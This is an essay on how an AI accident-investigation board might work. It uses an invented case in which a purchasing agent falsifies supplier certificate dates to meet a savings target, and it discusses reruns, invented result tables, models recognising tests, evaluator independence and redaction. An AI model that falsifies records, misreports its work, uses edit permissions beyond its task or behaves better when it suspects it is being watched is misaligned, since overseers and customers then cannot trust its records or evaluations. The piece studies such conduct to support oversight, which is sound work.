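*Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to tell whether bad intent lies behind a model's behaviour, recommends first reading the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then testing them by changing the environment. The paper tries this method on six simulated tasks. Because nobody can look up the model's real reason, the paper requires independent experiments to agree before it accepts an explanation.

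In the caterer's case, the agent mentions the savings target before 22 of the 31 false dates that have logs. Before the other nine, it mentions only the blocked order. In several places it writes that the supplier has "probably renewed", which might be an excuse or a careless but honest guess. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who looked further into alarming behaviour by models have largely found benign explanations. The board would therefore need more evidence than the transcript before calling the model misaligned.

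The board rebuilds the purchasing system from copies of the caterer's records and runs the original model 200 times with the savings target and 200 times without it. It then does the same with a comparison model of similar capability from another developer. Every rerun includes the same ten blocked orders. The board counts a rerun as a falsification if the agent enters at least one new date without evidence that the supplier has renewed its certificate.

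This table gives four invented sets of results. Each number is a count of falsifications in 200 reruns.

| Likely explanation | Original model, with target | Original model, no target | Comparison model, with target | Comparison model, no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 70 | 64 | 6 | 4 |
| The target | 70 | 6 | 66 | 4 |
| Both | 72 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Something else in the system | 70 | 66 | 68 | 64 |

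If the original model falsifies records with or without the target, and the comparison model rarely does, the original model is the most likely cause. If both models falsify records only when they have the target, the most likely cause is the managers' instructions. If both models do it in all conditions, investigators should look at what all 800 reruns have in common, such as the message asking for a valid date. They could reword the message and repeat the reruns. The board's own reconstruction might also contain a mistake that encourages falsification.

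Suppose the board gets the results in the row marked "Both". The original model falsifies records in 36% of reruns with the target and 8% without it, while the comparison model does so in 9% and 1%. Starting from 1%, adding the target raises the rate by eight points, and switching to the original model raises it by seven. If the two effects added up, the original model with the target would reach 16%. The other 20 points appear only when the original model is given the target.

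The board cannot assign each company a percentage of the blame, as a court might want, because most of the falsifications needed both causes. The separate rates are still useful. The developer's other customers should know that the model falsified records in 8% of reruns with no savings target, and the caterer that switching to a different model would still leave a 9% rate if it kept the target.

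### How the reruns could mislead

Chance is the easiest problem to deal with. For a rate of 36% in 200 reruns, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way. The fall from 36% to 8% is much too large to be chance. The difference between 8% and 9% could easily be, so the board could not say whether removing the target or replacing the model would have helped more.

The more tests the parties request, the more likely it is that some result will look significant by chance. If they proposed 20 further changes and none had an effect, about one would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold. The board should write down its main comparisons before the first rerun, and repeat the test behind any surprising result that turns up later.

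A small margin of error also applies only to the situation the board rebuilt. The model might behave differently if it could ask a manager for help, or if the supplier were a large company. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied when models take unauthorised actions by varying 12 factors independently and estimating the effect of each. A board could borrow this method, though each added factor would require more reruns and more argument about which factors to include.

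Removing the savings target could reduce falsifications simply by giving the agent fewer opportunities to falsify records. Without the target, the agent might keep using its regular suppliers and rarely come across an expired certificate, so the board includes the same ten blocked orders in every rerun. If investigators restart the agent halfway through the original transcript, its earlier reasoning may still mention the target they deleted from the instructions, and a comparison model would inherit decisions it might never have made. Starting from the beginning avoids these problems but loses the weeks of work that came before some of the real falsifications, so the board would probably have to run the test both ways.

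The model might also recognise the test. Suppose the original model writes that the setting looks artificial in 20 of the reruns with the target and 90 of those without it. Some of the apparent effect of removing the target could then come from the model behaving well because it suspects it is being watched. To check, the board could leave out those reruns, assuming that none of them included a falsification. The rates would then be 72 out of 180, or 40%, with the target, and 16 out of 110, or about 15%, without it. Removing the target would still reduce falsification, but by less than it first seemed. This check fails if the model suspected a test but did not write that down.

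The comparison model's results are open to a similar doubt. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She added that it is hard to tell whether companies have just trained their models to do well on alignment tests. A comparison model with a low rate of falsification may be more honest, or its developer may have trained it on exercises similar to the board's.

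The choice of comparison model can also decide the result. The developer would prefer one that cheats under pressure, because its own model would then look normal, while the caterer would prefer an unusually cautious one. Each party could propose a model, but the board has to choose before it sees any results, and two comparison models would be better than one. The board should also publish enough of the design for others to repeat the test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

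### What the board might conclude

The parties leave the investigation once they have reviewed the factual reports. In its submission, the developer writes that falsifications fell from 72 to 16 when the target was removed. The caterer writes that they fell from 72 to 18 with another company's model. Both statements are correct, and both submissions are in the public docket.

On this evidence, the board might find that the probable cause was the model's tendency to alter records that blocked its task, together with the caterer's decision to give it a demanding savings target and no independent check. The board might name the permissions the integrator granted as a contributing factor, because the agent could not have falsified the certificates without permission to edit them. It would recommend that the developer retrain the model and warn its customers, that the caterer change the target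 and check supplier records, and that the integrator revoke the permission everywhere.

The integrator's fix is the cheapest and perhaps the most reliable, but neither of the larger companies had any reason to draw attention to it. The developer and the caterer were arguing about why the agent tried to change the records, and the integrator would have been happy for that argument to continue.

### When the experts work for competitors

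The NTSB's practice of sharing confidential information among the parties would be harder to follow in an AI case. The integrator in the invented case builds software for several developers, and the caterer is considering a rival developer's model. Either company could profit from seeing the developer's training methods, whatever agreement its own representative had signed.

The board could give all parties the evidence of what the agent did, limit code and detailed logs to members of the relevant group, and let only the developer and the board see the training data. This would protect the developer but weaken the investigation, because the other parties could not notice anything missing from the training data, where the developer has most to hide. The board would have to hire someone else to check the data.

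The supply of such people is limited. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Gyges would go further, comparing evaluators with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff.

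For an AI board, a reasonable rule might ban investigators from owning shares in any AI developer and from working on a former employer's case for two years. They would also have to disclose close personal ties and leave a case if someone close to them had worked on the model. Some of the best candidates would refuse these terms. If the board applied Gyges's standard to the whole field, it might struggle to fill even one investigation team, so it would have to spend years training people who had never worked for a developer.

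### Protecting secrets without hiding the evidence

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. A board could follow the NTSB and publish commercial secrets when an important finding depends on them. But it should withhold instructions for causing serious harm even when a finding depends on them, and publish only the conclusion they support.

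The caterer's case would be fairly easy to publish, because telling the public how the agent changed a date is unlikely to help criminals much. A report on how an agent escaped from a sealed test environment would need more cuts.

Readers of a redacted report should at least know what is missing. In its October assessment of Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders with access might have interpreted it differently than METR did.

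An AI board could publish a similar table and let a small panel of security-cleared experts examine the withheld evidence. The panel would make the findings easier to trust, but each extra reader would increase the risk of a leak. Developers might also volunteer less information if the board, rather than the company, decided what counted as a secret.

The model's weights need the most protection, because anyone who copies them has the model. They should stay on the developer's secure computers, and investigators should go there to run their tests. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A board holding secrets from every major developer would attract more determined attackers, so it should keep as few secrets as possible.

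If investigators work on the developer's machines, the developer could watch what they do and learn which theories they are testing. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic gives its METR evaluators company equipment and workspace. That is convenient for risk assessments, but an accident board should bring its own computers for notes, interviews and analysis. It could use the developer's machines only to run the model and search the training data, under a rule that bars the developer from monitoring investigators more than security requires.

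### Choosing which incidents to investigate

Companies may eventually report far more AI incidents than a board could investigate. The outside investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of its models. At that price per incident, model use alone would cost $520 million a year for 1,300 incidents, roughly the NTSB's domestic caseload. That is more than three times the NTSB's budget request of $145 million.

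METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and thought a narrower first investigation could give the public some basic facts sooner. This is sensible, but someone has to define "serious". The school meals made nobody ill, so a rule based only on injuries would exclude them, even though the same agent might be buying medicines for a hospital.

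The board could be required to investigate any death or serious injury, and any case where an agent escaped its controls or deliberately hid its actions from people. It could choose to investigate other cases where many deployers used the same model or the companies involved disagreed about the cause. The caterer's case would qualify for both reasons. To limit political pressure, the board should publish its reasons whenever it declines a case that meets the criteria.

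The board should also investigate some minor incidents chosen at random. If it investigates only the worst events, it can miss a common fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose it receives 5,000 minor reports in a year and makes a short inquiry into 50 of them. If 5% of the reports share a hidden cause, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will have that cause. If only 1% share it, the chance falls to about 40%. The board would spend some of its time on trivial mistakes, and its staff might still fail to recognise the fault. Random selection also cannot find incidents that no company reports.

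### Staff, computers and AI analysts

The caterer's case might take 12 people six months, with the work divided among the logs, the model's behaviour, its training and the caterer's management. Ten cases of that size a year would need 60 full-time investigators. At $500,000 each in pay and overheads, they would cost $30 million a year, about a fifth of the NTSB's budget request. These assumptions are rough, and the total leaves out the short inquiries, security staff and computing.

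Ordinary government salaries would not attract many people who can assess how a company trained a large model. Congress could exempt the board from federal pay limits and let it hire researchers from universities and evaluation organizations for fixed terms. It might also bar them for a year afterwards from working for any company they had investigated. Higher pay would cause resentment at other safety agencies, and the job restriction would put off younger researchers who hoped to join a developer. But the board would be competing for staff with nonprofits as well as AI companies. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents.

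Even a well-paid staff could not read everything. The 800 reruns would produce 800 transcripts, on top of five weeks of the agent's real work and millions of training exercises. The board would need AI models to analyze most of this, despite the mistakes such models made in the OpenAI investigation. At a minimum, the board should not rely only on a model from a company under investigation. It could give the same transcripts to two models from different developers and have people read every case on which the two disagreed. If the models were downloadable, the board could run them on its own computers.

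The models might still make the same mistake, so investigators should also mix in transcripts whose answers they already know. If an analyst missed 5 falsifications out of 50, its true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22%. The board would need several hundred of these transcripts to measure the rate well, and people would have to prepare and check them by hand. Without them, the board should be very reluctant to report that an agent never did something merely because no analyst found it.
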